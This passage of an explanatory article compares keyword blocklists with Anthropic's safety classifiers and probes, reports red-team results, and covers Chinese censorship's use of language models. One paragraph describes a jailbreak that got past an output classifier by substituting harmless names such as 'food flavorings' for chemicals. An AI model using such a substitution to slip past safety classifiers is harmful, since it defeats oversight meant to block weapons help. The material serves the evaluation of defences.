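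Running a check that takes little compute before one that takes more is an old idea. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for finding objects in pictures, in which a quick first step rejected most of the image. OpenAI screens for biology in two stages. According to a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the first is a fast classifier that decides whether the content is related to biology.

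A word list could do something similar for undisguised text. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98 percent of the targeted biology documents, and its many false alarms would matter much less if a second check followed. But the scientists who wrote those documents weren't trying to hide their subject.

### What Anthropic's classifiers block, and at what cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of filters that judge meaning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model wrote example requests and replies of both kinds. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these to add variety, then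 used them to train an input classifier and an output classifier. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since an output classifier might not understand a coded reply.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a method that got answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, Claude.ai.

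An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95 percent of automated attacks that used methods absent from its training, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. The refusal figure reflects only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The human testers attacked the prototype, so their failure to beat it doesn't show how well the usable version would have resisted them.

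Further testing of this design exposed a weakness that Weibo's censors would have recognised. Attackers told the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless terms such as "food flavorings". The output classifier checked only the reply, which looked innocent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request that set up the substitution. They then reduced the computation it needed in two steps.

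| System | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

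The newest design clearly saves a lot of computing. If the older design needed about 24 percent more computing, as in the 2025 paper, the newest one would need less than 1 percent more. The differences in security are much less certain. At the third system's rate, testers would have expected to find 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on the newest one. They found one, and the difference could easily be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme also found methods that worked on all the target questions against the third system, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

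Most of the drop in refusal rates happened before the newest system. The 2026 paper compares its rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent the year before, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. The 2025 and 2026 rates are also hard to compare because the classifiers covered different subjects and had different thresholds.

The probe in the newest system does the job a word list would do in the two-stage example. It takes numbers the protected model has already calculated while processing the text, multiplies each by a learned weight, and uses the total to estimate how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word) for a medium-sized open model. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

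In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single token with a misleadingly high score wouldn't flag the whole text. A keyword filter flags a text after a single match. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but that matters less in a first stage, which only passes suspicious exchanges to a second. The first stage passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the second cleared roughly 99 percent of that.

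An operator could add broader words to the imaginary word list until it passed on 5.5 percent instead of about 1 percent, but a message in cipher would still contain none of the listed words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites research that found probes defend against ciphers better than separate language models do. This makes sense because the protected model has to decipher the message to answer it, and the probe works on that model's own calculations.

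These classifiers cover a few very dangerous subjects. Out of a million messages, the newest system would refuse about 500 and the imaginary list flagged 10,079, though that list wasn't limited to weapons. The figures also come from the company that built the classifiers, and an automated attack later got past the ones it had deployed.

### Chinese censors and language models

Chinese censors have more experience with word lists than anyone, and they have begun to use language models too. In March 2025, the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press and internet, described a dataset that Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari had found on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. It consisted mostly of articles, each accompanied by the same instruction for a language model to sort the text into one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". Global Voices' *China is rushing to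 develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) lists its size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items.

The three highest-priority categories were military affairs, social developments and current affairs. "Social developments" included social problems, disputes about people's livelihoods, and emergencies, a range that no list of words could cover. When a train crashed near Wenzhou in 2011, TOM-Skype's operators took eight months to add keywords about it. A language model with the leaked instruction could have put the first report of the crash in the right category without knowing the name of the town. In a test described in China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), Baidu's chatbot responded to the instruction with a category in a format that other programs can process.

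The leaked dataset is evidence of sorting by topic, which is only a first step towards censorship. It included official announcements as well as sensational posts, and nothing in the published analysis shows that the model decided what to delete. The model also put articles about officials sentenced for corruption in two different categories. The China Media Project examined only a small part of the data and couldn't confirm whether Baidu had made the dataset or what it was for. Xiao Qiang, who researches Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told reporters that such a model would be much more efficient and precise than keyword filtering and manual review. That is plausible, but the leak contains no error rates to support it.

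Word lists are still in use. *The party's AI*, by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes six methods that Chinese companies combine. One is keyword filtering, which companies now also apply to text from images and transcripts of speech. The others include automated moderation, control over what the platform recommends, and human reviewers for doubtful cases. Providers of AI services must also submit their keyword blocklist with their licence application, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise.

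Lists remain useful to censors who need to block a specific phrase quickly. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years. A WeChat user then joked about "immortality" in a message to a colleague, who never received it. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) presents this as an example of censorship by AI, but a new blocklist entry would explain it just as well.

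Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, also argues that censorship weakens the models used to enforce it. People who fear punishment say less and use more coded language, so developers have fewer examples to train a classifier on. Posts from foreign platforms fill the gap only partly, because people there write about Chinese politics differently. This problem is probably worse for a classifier that learns from labelled posts than for a general language model, which can follow a written description of what to look for. But neither can easily recognise a code that depends on very recent news, and the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up against COVID-19 restrictions had no text to classify.

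Companies therefore still employ people to review posts. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Most offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), a low salary for office work in a Chinese city. Besides reviewing posts, the employees had to report the software's false alarms and misses, along with new slang and coded references. Engineers who spoke anonymously to the news outlet Initium Media compared searching for euphemisms that keyword filters might miss to "Whac-a-Mole".

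In September 2026, Xinhua reported that large platforms had expanded their databases of known violations, including manipulated faces and cloned voices, and that Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots had tightened their review of output. Like a word list, such a database quickly catches copies of what it already contains, but somebody has to keep adding to it.

### Keeping a list in working order

An operator that keeps a list can avoid many of the problems researchers found in older lists. The simplest measure is to give each entry an expiry date and delete it then unless someone renews it. WeChat's rules about the 2017 party congress stayed in force for 96 days on average, while in 2015 GuaGua was still using a list from about 2004. If an operator adds 50 entries a week and each expires after 13 weeks, the list will level off at 650 entries plus any renewals. Without expiry dates, it would reach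 7,800 entries after three years.

Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 different censorship rules on eight search platforms in China. If a list that size were neglected, reviewing it at two minutes per rule would take 2,000 hours, about a year of work for one person. Giving each entry an expiry date spreads out the reviews and removes forgotten entries automatically. Chinese providers have less freedom to let entries expire, because the standard for generative AI recommends at least 10,000, which gives them a reason to keep useless ones. Entries for permanent topics need later expiry dates, and an entry for a secret key should last until the company changes the key.

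Before letting an entry block anything, the operator can run it on recent traffic and have someone read a sample of the matches. Anthropic tested its newest classifiers similarly, running them on real conversations without letting them block any. If none of 300 randomly chosen matches is harmful, then probably fewer than 1 percent of all the entry's matches are. If Albuquerque's schools had tested "assault" this way, they would probably have seen the news articles it matched before students lost access to them. The operator needs to repeat the test because a harmless word can suddenly become common, as "Paris" did during the 2024 Olympics.

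Misses are much harder to measure. In the example of a million messages, the list flags 10,079 and leaves 20 harmful ones among the other 989,921, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged messages to find one. A classifier that checks every message can do most of this searching, and each harmful message that it catches but the list misses is a possible new entry for the list. Chinese standards also call for regular testing. The 2024 draft required providers to update their test questions every month, according to Bit Wise, but didn't require anyone to try to trick the model. A test set with only plain wording will overstate how well any word list works.

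Combination rules are most useful for a single story or incident whose key words are all common, but they can miss many messages. If users write each of three listed terms in its plain form 80 percent of the time, independently of the other two, a rule that requires all three will catch only about half of the messages (0.8³ = 0.51). An operator who counts matches can find the few rules that deserve most of the attention. For example, one in eight of WeChat's congress rules did an estimated 95 percent of the blocking.

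Finally, the operator has to test the list with harmful and harmless messages in every language its users write, because a word can be sensitive in one language and ordinary in another. *Gift* is German for "poison", so if the filter ignores capitalization, a German entry for it will flag English messages that mention a gift. An English entry for "die" will flag almost any German text, because *die* is one of the German words for "the".

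Filters also miss different things in different languages and scripts. Kimi's input filter blocked a question about China's leader in Simplified characters but not in Traditional ones. Classifiers have the same problem with languages they lack training in. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese-language models behind the main censorship systems can't filter posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which have too few speakers to attract commercial developers. The Chinese government is funding models for these languages, and some companies advertise for reviewers who can read them.
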